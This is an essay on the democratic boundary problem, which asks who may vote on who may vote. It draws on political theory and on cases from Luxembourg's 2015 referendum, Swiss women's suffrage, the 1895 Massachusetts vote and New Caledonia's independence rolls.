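# Deciding whose moral views count when the answer depends on which moral view is right

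## How a moral view can choose its own judges

Moral views differ about which beings matter and which of those beings should have a say in a group's decisions. A group that adopts one of these views may thereby settle who takes part in its later decisions, which may include whether to keep the view. The view can then determine who judges it. The closest problem in political theory is the boundary problem, which is that deciding democratically who belongs to the electorate already requires an electorate.

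On 7 June 2015, Luxembourg's citizens voted on whether foreigners who had lived in the country for more than ten years should be able to vote in national elections. Foreigners made up about 46 per cent of the 565,000 inhabitants (DW, *Luxembourg rejects foreigners' vote*, 2015), but they could not vote on the question. The proposal was rejected by 78.02 per cent of voters (Chronicle.lu, 2025). Democracy International, a coalition that campaigns for democracy, called this a classic dilemma, in which a restricted group votes on whether others may join it. The citizens who voted no applied a view about who should vote, and their victory left the decision with the electorate that had just endorsed that view. If the other side had won, the next vote on the matter would have included many people with an obvious reason to keep the change.

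### Mattering and having a say

A being has moral status if it has interests that others must take into account for its own sake. It has standing if a collective decision counts its own views or votes. A citizen of Luxembourg who votes against letting her Portuguese neighbour vote would deny him standing, but she may still grant him moral status, believing that his health and wages matter exactly as much as her own. The electorate, which political theorists also call the demos, is everyone with standing in a given decision.

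Infants have moral status on nearly every view, but no country lets them vote. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, groups minors, future generations and animals as beings whom policies affect but who cannot take part in decisions themselves, though proxies could speak or vote for them. The distinction between having moral status and having a vote is easy to miss even when everyone concerned is an adult human. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, criticizes theorists for inferring political equality among the members of an electorate from the moral equality of all human beings, which does not follow without an argument.

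Two principles are the usual candidates for that argument. The all-affected principle says that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius 2004) supports it with an invented case. The United States government plans a nuclear test and can hold it in Nevada, where the fallout will harm only Americans, or near the southern border, where the wind will carry all the fallout into Mexico. Americans vote in a referendum and choose the border site. Most people will think this vote was democratically flawed, but it was not if existing states determine who belongs to the electorate.

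In the version that Arrhenius defends, people's influence should grow with what they have at stake, and "a say" can be a veto or merely a right to be heard. He also restricts the effects that count. Someone whose well-being suffers because he is disgusted by what a neighbour reads should still get no power over what the neighbour reads. So the principle cannot pick out an electorate until somebody supplies a view about which interests count, and whose. The fallout would also come down on cattle, and it might harm children not yet conceived. Whether either group belongs among the affected depends on a view about moral status that the principle leaves open.

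The all-subjected principle, which Song calls the coercion principle, gives a say to everyone who must obey a decision, or whom the state can coerce under it. It looks narrower, and its defenders often prefer it for that reason. Even so, it would have given a say to many people without a vote in Luxembourg. Foreign residents and cross-border commuters made up 70 per cent of the workforce there, according to I-CONnect's *Should Foreigners Vote in National Legislative Elections?*, so most of the people working under the country's labour and tax rules had no vote on them. Arrhenius doubts that the principle is narrow at all. A Swede who never travels by car is still subject to the seat belt law, because she would face prosecution if she rode in a car without wearing one. By the same reasoning, everyone on earth is subject to South African law, since anyone who went there and broke it would face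 prosecution. A defender can answer by requiring actual exposure to a country's police and courts, but then has to say how much exposure is enough, and whether a two-week holiday would count.

Both principles conflict with using citizenship as the test. Song points out that citizenship includes expatriates whom the state's policies hardly affect and excludes long-term residents whom those policies affect every day.

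### A vote before every vote

The British lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956 that "the people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people." Robert Dahl, the American democratic theorist, complained in 1970 that the great political philosophers had almost entirely ignored this problem. Frederick Whelan named it the boundary problem in 1983 and gave the most pessimistic account of it. He concluded that democracy cannot settle who belongs to the group, because it is a method by which a group makes decisions and so presupposes the group.

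This conclusion rests on a regress. Suppose a country wants to decide a tax democratically, but its inhabitants disagree about whether foreign residents should vote on it. They agree to settle the disagreement by a vote. That vote also needs an electorate, and the same people will disagree, for the same reasons, about whether foreign residents should take part. They can hold another vote to settle that, but it needs an electorate too. They never reach a vote whose electorate was approved by a legitimate earlier vote, because each earlier vote would also need an approved electorate.

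Real disputes tend to stall at the first or second step. Arrhenius takes the example of Northern Ireland from Whelan. An old-style Unionist would accept a referendum in the United Kingdom, or perhaps in Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would regard either set of boundaries as gerrymandering. Both can be sincere democrats who promise to honour the result of a properly constituted vote, yet disagree about which boundaries would make it properly constituted.

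The economist Joseph Schumpeter stopped the regress by letting every people define itself. An observer may dislike a society that excludes women or a racial group, he thought, but has no ground for calling it undemocratic. This ends the chain of votes, but as Dahl replied in a passage that Song quotes, it would arguably make Britain a democracy at the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. In Schumpeter's view, the "people" is also whichever group already holds the power to define it, so he accepts the first electorate from history without examining it further.

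A better reply denies that the chain has to exist. In *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021) break the regress into two claims. The first is that a decision is democratic only if people adopted its rules democratically, including the rule about who votes, and adopted the rules for that earlier decision democratically, and so on without end. The second is that nobody can complete an infinite series of votes. If both are true, no democratic decision is possible. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson accept the second claim but reject the first, using the example of a monarch who is about to hand over power. He decrees that everyone shall have a fair and equal opportunity to argue about public matters, and the people then deliberate and vote unanimously. Their decision seems democratic even though a king made the rule, and even if the rule would have lost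 a vote. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson also argue that we ought to make at least some decisions democratically, which implies that doing so is possible. A determined sceptic will deny that we ought to, as they admit in a footnote, but the monarch example is hard to answer.

Arrhenius reaches a similar conclusion by separating democracy as an ideal from democracy as a method. He thinks we should use evidence and argument to find out whom a decision affects, as with any other question about which theory is right. He compares this to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that maximises well-being. Utilitarians argue about what well-being is, and none has proposed to settle the question by adopting whichever definition would maximise well-being.

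There is also a reason to hope that some such reply works. Some writers who think the regress has no solution value it as a basis for criticising ordinary ideas about who may vote. Beckman, Maltais and Hultin Rosenberg (2019) argue that it undermines such criticism instead. This seems right, because if every electorate equally lacks a warrant, it is hard to say what was worse about the one that excluded black southerners in the United States.

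### The circle that remains

Explaining where a first electorate gets its right to decide would stop the regress, but the circle would remain because it concerns the result. Suppose a monarch with full authority decrees that landowners shall vote, and the landowners then vote on whether only landowners should vote. No further decision is needed to authorize their vote, but there is still reason to wonder whether the winning view won on its merits or because of who was allowed to vote.

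The theoretical solutions do not remove this worry, because each relies on a moral view to decide who votes. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson propose that the reason democracy is valuable should determine who is included. If democracy is valuable because it gives people influence over what affects them, the people affected should vote. The philosopher Niko Kolodny holds that it is valuable as part of a society whose members relate to one another as equals. On his account, the electorate should be based on social relations, and nothing would be lost by leaving out Martians with whom Earth had no dealings. Arrhenius mentions democrats who value voting because it tends to reach correct answers. They have grounds to exclude anyone likely to do worse than chance. A utilitarian will distribute votes in whatever way produces the most welfare.

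All of these people can explain why the electorate should be the one they favour, but their explanations appeal to the moral views they disagree about. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson see this danger in utilitarianism, which might justify some very odd electorates when people have strong preferences about how others live. They answer that this oddity counts against explaining democracy's value by welfare alone. They may be right, but a utilitarian may not be persuaded, and the two sides can't settle the dispute by voting until they agree on who votes.

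A moral framework here is a general view about what is right or good, including which beings matter. A framework is self-supporting if it would win a vote among exactly the beings to which it gives standing. The following example uses invented numbers, with one whole vote for each member and a simple majority needed to win (fractional votes would change the counts).

Group A has 100 members, whose standing nobody disputes. Sixty of them hold the narrow view, that only A has standing. The other forty hold the wide view, that group B has standing too. All 50 members of B hold the wide view. If only A votes, the narrow view wins 60 to 40. If A and B both vote, the wide view wins 90 to 60. Each view is self-supporting because it wins among the people it gives standing to. As long as opinions stay the same, whichever electorate the group starts with will vote to keep itself every time the question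 comes up.

If B is unanimous, each view wins among the people it would count whenever the narrow view has between 51 and 74 supporters in A, not just 60. With fewer than 50, the narrow view loses even among A's own members, and with more than 75, it wins even when B votes too. (At exactly 50 or 75, one of the two votes is a tie.) The starting electorate decides the outcome only when support is between 51 and 74. Persuasion can still reverse that outcome, but how many people must change their minds depends on who votes first. With 60 supporters of the narrow view, if A begins alone, eleven of them must switch before B is admitted. If A and B begin together, sixteen supporters of the wide view must switch before B is excluded.

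The opinions could also be reversed. Sixty members of A now hold the wide view and forty the narrow one, while all fifty members of B hold the narrow view and think that they themselves should have no vote. A recent immigrant, for example, may think that national elections are a matter for those who grew up in the country. Among A, the wide view wins by 60 to 40, and B gains the vote. Among A and B, the narrow view then wins by 90 to 60, and B loses the vote again. Each view loses in the electorate that it prescribes, so neither is self-supporting. If every result takes effect at once and anyone may call another vote, the group will alternate between the two electorates indefinitely. If it votes only once, the outcome depends on which electorate it starts with, and a majority of those who then have standing would reject the arrangement that gives it to them.

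David Miller has argued that the all-affected principle is circular in a different way. Suppose that group X must choose between two policies, one of which harms group Y while the other leaves Y as it was. It seems that one must know which policy will win before one can say whether the choice affects Y, and so whether Y should vote. Arrhenius replies with an example in which the first policy gives X 10 and Y −10, and the second gives X 5 and Y 0. Ten units are at stake for Y whichever policy wins, so Y should have a say from the beginning. This reply works well against Miller, whose puzzle is about which policy will win, because everyone in the example agrees that a loss to Y would entitle Y to a say. Supporters of the narrow view deny that a loss to B would entitle B to a say, so measuring B's losses more carefully need not change their minds.

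### Why "let everyone decide" is no answer

Inviting everyone is not neutral between the two views, because in the example "everyone" means 100 people to one side and 150 to the other. The two principles of inclusion already support a very broad electorate. Song reads them as implying that virtually everyone in the world belongs in it, and Robert Goodin has argued for giving a vote to all who might be affected. But an organiser who sends out 150 invitations has adopted the electorate of the wide view, in which the wide view wins. If the opinions were reversed, the 150 voters would decide that she should have invited only 100.

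Arrhenius considers a single universal vote on what should count as being relevantly affected. He knows it could never take place, but offers it as an ideal to approximate, like the imagined agreements of social contract theory. Even an ideal vote needs a list of participants. Miller warns that the all-affected principle may require a universal electorate, by which he means every human being. Someone who thinks that animals have standing will object that this leaves out many billions of them. Animals and future people could not vote themselves, so somebody would have to appoint proxies and decide how many votes each proxy casts. Those choices could determine the result as surely as the choice of participants. We also can't assume that the regress would gradually lead to a universal electorate. Arrhenius credits the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz with the observation that each electorate in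 the regress need not be larger than the last.

Some democrats think a universal electorate would be bad anyway. Song argues that political equality requires real and equal opportunities for influence, which depend on some solidarity among voters. She thinks both suffer if the electorate becomes very large or changes with every issue, so she would limit it to the territory of the state. Her case rests on a view of what democracy is for, so it gives people who reject that view no reason to accept her electorate.

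### Four questions for real cases

Even if no electorate is neutral, we can still ask how much the circularity in choosing one affected an actual decision. To find out, we can ask who chose the first electorate, who could change it later, what means excluded people had of being heard, and whether starting with a different electorate would have changed the result.

In Luxembourg, existing law set the first electorate by reserving national elections for citizens, and a parliament elected by those citizens asked them whether to enfranchise foreign residents. The same citizens and their parliament kept the power to change the electorate later. The referendum was consultative, so parliament could legally have enfranchised foreigners anyway, but the justice minister, Félix Braz, said the government would respect the outcome, according to ElectionGuide. Foreign residents had some ways to be heard,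 since they could register for local elections, and ASTI, a non-profit that supports immigrant workers, was still commissioning polls on the question in 2025, according to Chronicle.lu.

Luxembourg's voters rejected the foreigners' vote by 163,362 to 46,031. (ElectionGuide lists these numbers under a neighbouring question about term limits, but its percentage matches the one Chronicle.lu reports for the foreigners' vote.) The national statistics office estimated that the reform would enfranchise at most 105,000 foreign residents, or almost exactly fifty newcomers for every hundred votes cast, the same proportion as B to A in the example. The narrow view had 78 supporters in a hundred, just above the range in which the starting electorate decides the outcome. Even if all 105,000 had voted yes, the proposal would still have lost by some 12,000 votes, supposing that the citizens voted as they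 did. DW gave a higher estimate, that the reform would enlarge the electorate by up to 50 per cent, or about 122,000 people. If all of them had voted yes, it would have narrowly passed. A broad reading of the all-subjected principle would also add the 150,000 or so people who commuted into Luxembourg to work under its labour laws, and together with the foreign residents they could have carried the vote easily.

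## Men voting on whether women may vote

Luxembourg's citizens voted once on whether to let foreigners vote. Swiss men voted twice on whether to let Swiss women vote at the federal level, refusing in 1959 and agreeing in 1971. In one small canton, men kept refusing to let women vote in cantonal matters until a court overruled them.

### Sent back to the men

Before the first of these votes, some women tried to get round the male electorate. The constitution of the canton of Vaud gave political rights to "tous les Suisses" over twenty, and Antoinette Quinche and other women argued that this included Swiss women. In *BGE 83 I 173* (1957), the Swiss Federal Supreme Court conceded that in everyday speech the word covers both sexes. But the men who adopted the text in 1885 had meant only men, and every authority since had read it that way. The judges considered themselves bound by that reading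 as firmly as by an unambiguous text. A different reading, they reasoned, would amend the constitution without the popular vote that an amendment required. Only men could take part in that vote, so the ruling left it to men to decide whether women could vote.

The government also left the question to men. According to Rielle (2010), in *«Der Staat, das ist der Mann»*, the Federal Council reported in 1951 that women's suffrage should begin in the municipalities and cantons, and that the time for a federal decision had not come because this had not happened. Before the 1959 vote, a speaker in the Swiss Parliament counted 25 cantonal ballots on full or partial suffrage for women, all of which had failed.

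The Council finally acted because it wanted to make civil-defence service compulsory for women. Suffragists threatened to discredit the plan under the motto "no duties without rights", and nine days before the vote on civil defence the Council presented a suffrage proposal. Only men could vote on the women's duty, and only 48.1 per cent approved it, according to Swissvotes, a database of federal votes. Parliament passed the suffrage proposal by 96 to 43 in one chamber and 26 to 12 in the other. Rielle warns against reading much into those margins, because many opponents voted for the proposal or abstained in order to get a popular vote. Some openly hoped that a defeat would end debate on the question for years.

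Swiss men rejected women's suffrage in federal matters on 1 February 1959. The Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *Bundesbeschluss über die Einführung des Frauenstimm- und -wahlrechts in eidgenössischen Angelegenheiten* puts the yes vote at 33.1 per cent of 978,666 valid votes. Only Geneva (60.0 per cent), Neuchâtel (52.2) and Vaud (51.3) had majorities in favour. In Appenzell Innerrhoden, 4.9 per cent voted yes, a little over a hundred men.

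Vaud's men gave women the cantonal vote on the same day, less than two years after the court had refused it to Quinche. Neuchâtel followed that autumn and Geneva in March 1960, and by 1971 both Basels, Ticino, Valais, Lucerne and Zurich had too. On 7 February 1971 men voted again on the federal question. The Swiss Federal Council's *Bericht des Bundesrates an die Bundesversammlung betreffend das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung* (1971) gives 621,109 yes and 323,882 no, or 65.7 per cent in favour. A majority of cantons also voted yes, but Innerrhoden's men voted no by 1,411 to 574.

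If as many women as men had voted in 1959, the proposal would have needed the support of more than 66.9 per cent of the women to win a popular majority, because 66.9 per cent of the men voted against it. The amendment also needed a majority of the cantons, which would have been harder to get, since men rejected it by more than three to one in thirteen of the twenty-five cantons and half-cantons. Women were certainly not unanimous, since a women's committee campaigned openly against the proposal, but the ballot could not show how many women agreed with the committee because only men could vote.

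### The assembly in Appenzell

The 1971 amendment gave women equal rights in federal votes, but its fourth paragraph left cantonal and municipal votes to cantonal law. Most of the remaining cantons soon let women vote too. The men of Uri, Schwyz, Obwalden, Glarus, St. Gallen and Thurgau had voted against the amendment in February 1971, but women in all six cantons had the cantonal vote by the end of 1972, according to Le News' *Some Swiss women had to wait until 1991 to vote* (2017). Only the two half-cantons of Appenzell still excluded women. In 1984 Appenzell Ausserrhoden rejected a proposal to let women take part in a one-off ballot on women's suffrage (Faessler 1985). Its men narrowly voted to admit women five years later.

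Innerrhoden had fewer than 14,000 inhabitants and made its laws at the Landsgemeinde, a yearly open-air assembly where a man proved his right to vote by carrying a sword, dagger or bayonet. The assembly refused women the vote in 1973, 1982 and April 1990. Caduff (2013) reports in *Die Einführung des Frauenstimmrechts im Kanton Appenzell Innerrhoden* that some youths under twenty entered the voters' ring in 1990 with no right to be there. Beat Graf, the head of the cantonal government, put them at about two per cent and thought they had hardly affected the results.

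The women of Innerrhoden had ways to be heard. They had voted in federal matters since 1971, and in June 1990 they and their allies submitted a new cantonal proposal with 1,162 signatures, 673 of them from women. About one in eight of those entitled to vote federally had signed. The cantonal government also supported them, although its motives were mixed. Its minutes from the previous year (Canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, *Standeskommission Protokolle und Akten 1989*, 1989) record the hope that signs of progress might stop a complaint by Theresa Rohner, a local woman, or persuade the federal judges to take their time over it.

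After the refusal, campaigners wanted an extra assembly that autumn. Graf told the cantonal parliament that one would be useful only if it approved women's suffrage, and he saw no real chance of that. Another member expected the men to refuse again out of defiance. So the parliament put the matter off until the regular assembly of 1991, hoping to persuade more voters by then. Graf said the most frequent opponents were men between twenty and thirty.

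Meanwhile, the Federal Council warned on 1 October 1990 that it would begin amending the federal constitution if neither the court nor the assembly gave women the vote. Swiss voters of both sexes would then have decided whether to impose the change on Innerrhoden. The canton's men and the country's voters would probably have reached opposite results, and each group had some claim to decide. The dispute over Northern Ireland raised the same problem, but here the larger electorate included the women whom the smaller one excluded.

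### What the court read anew

The court ruled unanimously on 27 November 1990, after three and a half hours. It did not admit Rohner's complaint, because she had not asked it to annul an assembly decision, but it upheld two others brought by women and men of the canton.

The disputed text, Article 16 of the cantonal constitution of 1872, gave a vote at the assembly to all citizens of the canton and other resident Swiss citizens over twenty. It excluded criminals and bankrupts and did not mention women. Legal Anthology's *The Protection of Political Rights for Woman in the Swiss Cantons* explains that the judges now read its words for citizens as covering both sexes. The court had refused to adopt much the same reading for Quinche, but since June 1981 the federal constitution had contained an article on the equality of men and women.

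The canton relied on the paragraph that left cantonal votes to cantonal law. The court answered that this paragraph was meant to avoid meddling in the cantons' organisation without compelling reasons, and not to create an exception to an equality article adopted ten years later. The paragraph would still have a use, such as letting cantons set different voting ages. The judges also had to explain why they could review Article 16, since the federal parliament had approved it in 1971 and 1979. They reasoned that parliament could not have tested it against the equality article, which did not yet exist.

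A gentler ruling could have left the final vote to the men by annulling the 1990 refusal and instructing the canton to accept the new proposal in 1991. According to Caduff, the court rejected this option, reasoning that it could not prescribe both a vote and its result. The ruling took effect at once because the canton had already had nine years to act.

Women had voted federally since 1971, so the electorate that adopted the equality article in 1981 included them, whereas no woman had voted on Article 16. But probably few voters in 1981 thought they were overruling the narrower electorate in Innerrhoden, because the Federal Council had said before the vote that it expected the cantonal exception to survive, and legal scholars disagreed about it. The court relied instead on the principle that old provisions should be read in light of present circumstances and views, which leaves judges much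 room to decide what those views are.

In a later case, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *Landsgemeinde vote on total constitutional revision upheld* cited the Innerrhoden ruling for a right to a correctly composed electorate. On this approach, leaving women out is a defect in a vote, which a court can examine like a miscount. Excluded people must then be able to complain, and here the court had already avoided a small circle of its own. When women from Ausserrhoden challenged an election of 1987, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *Stimmrechtsbeschwerde inadmissible for failure to exhaust cantonal remedies* accepted that they could sue even though their right to vote was the point in dispute. (It dismissed their case because they had not gone through the cantonal authorities first.)

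Graf said "I'm relieved" after the 1990 ruling, according to Time's *Into the 20th Century*. The Los Angeles Times' *Male Voters' Bastion Falls in Switzerland* reported that women made up about half of the 4,000 people at the next assembly. One speaker complained of "outside interference" and wanted to replace the assembly with ballot boxes. The men and women present voted overwhelmingly to keep the assembly.

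### Asking the women of Massachusetts

One alternative is to ask the excluded people themselves. In 1895 the Massachusetts legislature ordered a non-binding referendum on whether women should be able to vote in municipal elections, and let women take part. According to the National Park Service's *Anti-Suffrage in Massachusetts*, both sides thought it was a political stunt, though both campaigned hard.

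The proposal lost by 187,837 votes to 109,174, as Ballotpedia's *1895 ballot measures* records, but men and women voted very differently. The Massachusetts Historical Society's *Massachusetts Debates a Woman’s Right to Vote* gives 96 per cent support among the women who voted and 32 per cent among the men. About 23,000 women voted, according to When and Where in Boston's *Women’s suffrage is overwhelmingly approved by Massachusetts voters*. Together these figures imply the following split. (When and Where in Boston attributes nearly the whole statewide total to men, which does not fit the 32 per cent.)

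| | Votes cast | Yes | No | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | about 23,000 | about 22,000 | about 900 | 96% |
| Men | about 274,000 | about 87,000 | about 187,000 | 32% |

Twelve men voted for every woman who did. Even if only half as many women as men had been eligible, women's turnout would have been about a sixth of men's. Opponents of suffrage concluded that most women did not want the vote. A leaflet listed as *No woman suffrage vote* in the Lewis Suffrage Collection used the result to argue that women would not get the vote until most of them wanted it. Within a month, the Massachusetts Man Suffrage Association published its own analysis, Lowell and Saunders' *The woman suffrage vote*, which a women's anti-suffrage association reprinted for readers in New York.

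The inference is weak, because the opponents had urged women to stay away from the polls. A woman who stayed at home might have been following that advice, might have been indifferent, or might have supported suffrage but thought a non-binding vote was not worth the trouble. A convinced opponent also had a principled reason to stay at home, since she thought women should not vote. We can therefore learn little about how many women were opposed from the 900 or so who voted no. For the same reason, the 96 per cent support among women who voted does not measure the opinion of women in general. About 85,000 more women voters would have carried the proposal at that level of support, but the women who stayed at home were surely less keen than those who voted.

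Even a reliable count would not settle whether the leaflet's test was fair. The test made each woman's right to vote depend on what most other women wanted, and nobody applied such a test to men. In the Swiss referendum of 1971, 42 per cent of eligible men did not vote, and it would be odd to conclude that they, or the men who did vote, should lose the right.

The Swiss Federal Council recalled in its message of 1957 that a member of parliament had raised the possibility of consulting women too, perhaps by some means other than a trial vote. The city of Zurich carried out a survey of women, Statistik Stadt Zürich's *Zürcher Frauenbefragung 1955* (1955). One advantage of a survey over a vote is that women who oppose women's suffrage can answer it without contradicting themselves.

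### Households, soldiers and subjects

The Massachusetts opponents wanted women to use their influence on men instead of voting. This fits the view that the household is the unit of politics and the husband speaks for it. The law of the time partly reflected this view. The Acton Historical Society cites a newspaper writer of 1895 who listed the privileges women had because the law did not treat them as fully independent of their husbands. For instance, if a wife committed a misdemeanour in her husband's presence, the law excused her on the presumption that he had coerced her.

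The writer's list is a clever answer to the all-subjected principle, since a person whom the law excuses is less subject to it. But the excuse covered only some offences, and it didn't help widows or unmarried women. If households were really the voting unit, each should have had one vote. In Innerrhoden, a household with a father and three grown sons had four votes, and a widow living with her daughters had none.

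Opponents in the Swiss campaign of 1959 relied more on military service. They said the state was the man because men had to defend it. That implies an electorate of everyone liable to serve, but Article 16 in Innerrhoden did not exclude men who were unfit to serve. The argument also gave suffragists an opening as soon as the government wanted women for civil defence. Other opponents thought Switzerland's frequent votes on laws required special political abilities, and implied that women lacked them. An electorate based on ability would need a test, but men did not have to pass one to vote.

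Supporters appealed to justice and argued that women's economic and social duties had come to resemble men's. The argument about duties suggests an electorate of all adults with such duties, including many foreigners. None of the official proposals went that far. The 1971 amendment gave the vote to Swiss men and women. The citizenship requirement, which later kept foreign residents out of Luxembourg's referendum, was never at issue.

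### Why the men gave way

In 1959 the view that only men should vote was self-supporting, because it won a majority among men, the only people entitled to vote under that view. By 1971 it no longer had that majority. Several explanations for this change are plausible, but the evidence for each is incomplete.

Women sometimes had something to offer in exchange for the vote. In the United States, suffragists offered to support the First World War, according to Mass Moments' *November 2, 1915*, and President Wilson came to call women's suffrage a necessary war measure. The Swiss quarrel over civil defence involved a similar bargain. It explains why the Federal Council acted when it did, but it did not persuade the voters, who rejected the proposal two to one.

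Another explanation is that men became used to women voting. Swissvotes suggests that the example of the cantons where women could already vote helped the supporters in 1971 more than any argument. As a rough check, the official results show that support rose between 1959 and 1971 by an average of 37 percentage points in the nine cantons that had certainly enfranchised women between the two votes, and by 28 points in the fifteen that had not. (Fribourg is left out because accounts of its date differ.) In Valais, one of the nine, support rose from 30.5 to 79.9 per cent, but in Thurgau, one of the fifteen, only from 19.9 to 44.1. The gap between the two groups fits the explanation, but opinion may have been changing faster in those nine cantons anyway, which would also explain why they enfranchised women first. Since support rose by more than twenty points in every canton, most of the change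 must have had some other cause.

Outside pressure is one possible explanation for why some men changed their votes. In 1968 the Federal Council planned to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with a reservation about women's suffrage. According to Legal Anthology, women's organisations protested and the Council of Europe refused the exception. The second referendum followed. In Innerrhoden, Graf said he knew of opponents who had changed sides because of the damage to the canton's image. This suggests that embarrassment persuaded some men whom arguments about justice had not.

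Both sides in 1959 also speculated about how women would vote. Opponents warned of Bolshevism, and supporters replied that women leaned to the right. Such calculations may have influenced politicians, but two of the main parties left their voters free to decide, so it is hard to identify a party that pushed the change through because it expected to gain from it.

People often said Innerrhoden held out so long because its men feared for their assembly, which would have to hold twice as many voters. Mock (1988), in *Das Frauenstimmrecht in Appenzell Innerrhoden*, finds this explanation superficial. Graf's experience supports her, since he believed some men would rather have abolished the assembly than shared it.

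### What the men's votes could settle

Swiss men refused women the vote in 1959 and granted it in 1971. If the men's agreement in 1971 is what entitled women to vote, then their refusal in 1959 was an equally good reason to keep women out. Anyone who thinks the refusal wronged women must therefore hold that women's claim to the vote did not depend on the men's agreement.

A defender could reply that the two results differ because people can give up a privilege they had no right to keep, and cannot complain afterwards. This is a fair point about the 621,109 men who voted yes, but it does not explain why the other 323,882 had to accept the result. If they had to accept it because the men as a body had authority over the question, then the refusal of 1959 was valid too. In practice a vote may help the losers accept a change, but opponents in Innerrhoden accepted the change there without one.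 A witness quoted by Swissinfo found them surprisingly calm in 1991, as though the ruling had been a sign from God.

The men's vote of 1971 is better seen as evidence that women should be able to vote. Two-thirds of the voters chose to share their power, so their view at least did not come from an interest in keeping it. An electorate's vote to keep its privileges shows very little about whether it deserves them, because one would expect that result anyway. One would also expect a mixed electorate to confirm women's right to vote.

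The men who voted in 1971 decided more than whether women should vote. The amendment gave women equal rights in federal matters but let each canton decide who could vote in cantonal ones, and no woman could vote on that exception. This is a problem for the view that it no longer matters who voted because the result was just. Perhaps the amendment needed the exception to win over enough cantons, and a mixed electorate might have kept it. But because of it, the women of Innerrhoden went nineteen more years without a vote in their own canton.

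## New Caledonia's dispute over who may vote on independence

People in New Caledonia, a French territory in the South Pacific, disagree about who belongs there, whereas nobody in Innerrhoden doubted that its women belonged to the canton. Who counts as belonging could decide whether New Caledonia becomes an independent country. Its political parties knew this, and in 1998, twenty years before the first vote on independence, they agreed on who could vote.

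### Two claims to one territory

France took possession of New Caledonia in 1853. The Kanaks, whose ancestors already lived there then, are the largest group but not a majority. In the late 1990s they made up about 44 per cent of the 197,000 inhabitants. The Caldoches, long-settled people of European descent, made up about 30 per cent. These shares come from 21 residents whose complaint led to the UN Human Rights Committee's decision in *Ms. Marie-Hélène Gillot v. France* (2002). Most of the other inhabitants had roots in mainland France, Wallis and Futuna, Polynesia or Asia.

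Loyalists, who want to stay French, hold that every long-term resident has an equal claim to vote on the territory's future. They argue that a nurse who has worked in Nouméa for twenty years will live with the result just as her Kanak neighbour will. Supporters of independence, most of them Kanak, hold that self-determination is a remedy for colonisation and belongs first to the colonised people. They accept that settlers who arrived by an agreed date may also vote, but not that France may outvote the Kanaks by sending more people.

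They have some reason to worry about this. In 1972 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, issued a circular that recommended settling outsiders in New Caledonia to counter demands for independence, according to Tahiti Infos' *Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026). If one side can influence who moves in, counting every resident is not neutral. But the nurse had no part in Messmer's policy, and a rule that keeps her from voting penalizes her for it.

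A simplified example shows how much the choice of electorate could matter. Suppose 44 of every 100 registered voters are Kanaks who all want independence, and the other 56 all oppose it. If everyone votes, independence loses by 56 to 44. If the rules leave out eight recent arrivals, about the share excluded in 1998, it still loses by 48 to 44. If they leave out nineteen, the share missing from the roll for local elections in 2023, it wins by 44 to 37. Real voters do not divide strictly by ancestry, and some of the excluded people were Kanak.

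In 1987 France held a referendum on independence that was open to anyone with three years' residence. Voters overwhelmingly chose to stay French, and deadly violence broke out again.

### Three rolls for three kinds of vote

The two sides made peace in 1988 and planned another referendum for 1998, in which only people resident since 1988 could vote. As the date approached, they decided that an all-or-nothing vote was too dangerous and negotiated a new agreement that kept the restricted electorate, according to a document of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament.

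The French government, the FLNKS (the main pro-independence coalition) and the RPCR (the main loyalist party) signed the new agreement, the Nouméa Accord, on 5 May 1998. In the preamble, available in English in PA-X's *Agreement on New Caledonia (Noumea Accord)* (1998), they acknowledged that colonisation had deprived the Kanaks of their identity and that the other communities had "acquired a legitimacy to live there". They created a New Caledonian citizenship and promised that "the people concerned" would vote on full sovereignty after twenty years.

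The Accord led to three electoral rolls. The French senator Canayer (2026) sets out the conditions for each in *Proposition de loi organique portant intégration des natifs dans le corps électoral*. In outline, these were the conditions before a change in 2026.

| Roll | Used for | Who could vote |
|---|---|---|
| General | French national, European and municipal elections | Everyone who met the ordinary French rules |
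| Referendum | Votes on independence | Registered voters who could vote in 1998, who had Kanak customary status, who were born in the territory and had their main interests there, or who had lived there for twenty years by the end of 2014; also some people with a qualifying parent |
| Provincial | The three provincial assemblies and the Congress, the territory's parliament | People resident since 1988; people already on the general roll in 1998, once they had lived there for ten years; and many of the children of both groups |

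The provincial and referendum rolls each include some people the other excludes. Someone who moved from Paris in 1996 and registered before the 1998 vote could help elect the Congress after ten years, but could never vote on independence without family ties in the territory. Someone born in Nouméa in 2001, whose parents had arrived the year before, could vote on independence but not for the Congress.

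The provincial roll caused the most trouble because the signatories had agreed on its wording but not on what it meant. The rules admitted people with ten years' residence if they appeared on a list of those whom the restrictions excluded. If officials updated the list every year, any newcomer could vote after ten years. If the rules meant only the 1998 list, nobody who arrived later could ever qualify. The Constitutional Council supported the first reading. The independence parties rejected it, and a later report of the Assemblée nationale accuses them of going back on their signature. In 2007 a constitutional amendment, reproduced in a Sénat report, adopted the second reading by tying the roll to the 1998 list.

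This "freeze" made the roll more restrictive every year. The provincial roll left out 7.46 per cent of the voters on the general roll in 1999 and 19.28 per cent in 2023. Because the date is fixed, people who arrived since 1998 stay excluded for life, whereas a sliding ten-year rule would have ended each newcomer's exclusion. Until 2026, many of their locally born children were excluded too.

### Three referendums and a boycott

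The referendum roll came into use in 2018, with these official results.

| Date | For independence | Against | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2018 | 43.3% | 56.7% | 81.0% |
| 4 October 2020 | 46.7% | 53.3% | 85.7% |
| 12 December 2021 | 3.5% | 96.5% | 43.9% |

Independence lost even though the roll excluded some newcomers. Adding the excluded residents would probably have made the defeats larger. A narrower roll could have reversed the second result, in 2020, when only about 10,000 votes separated the two sides. Excluding about 10,000 more opponents, or 6.5 per cent of those who cast a valid vote, would have produced a tie.

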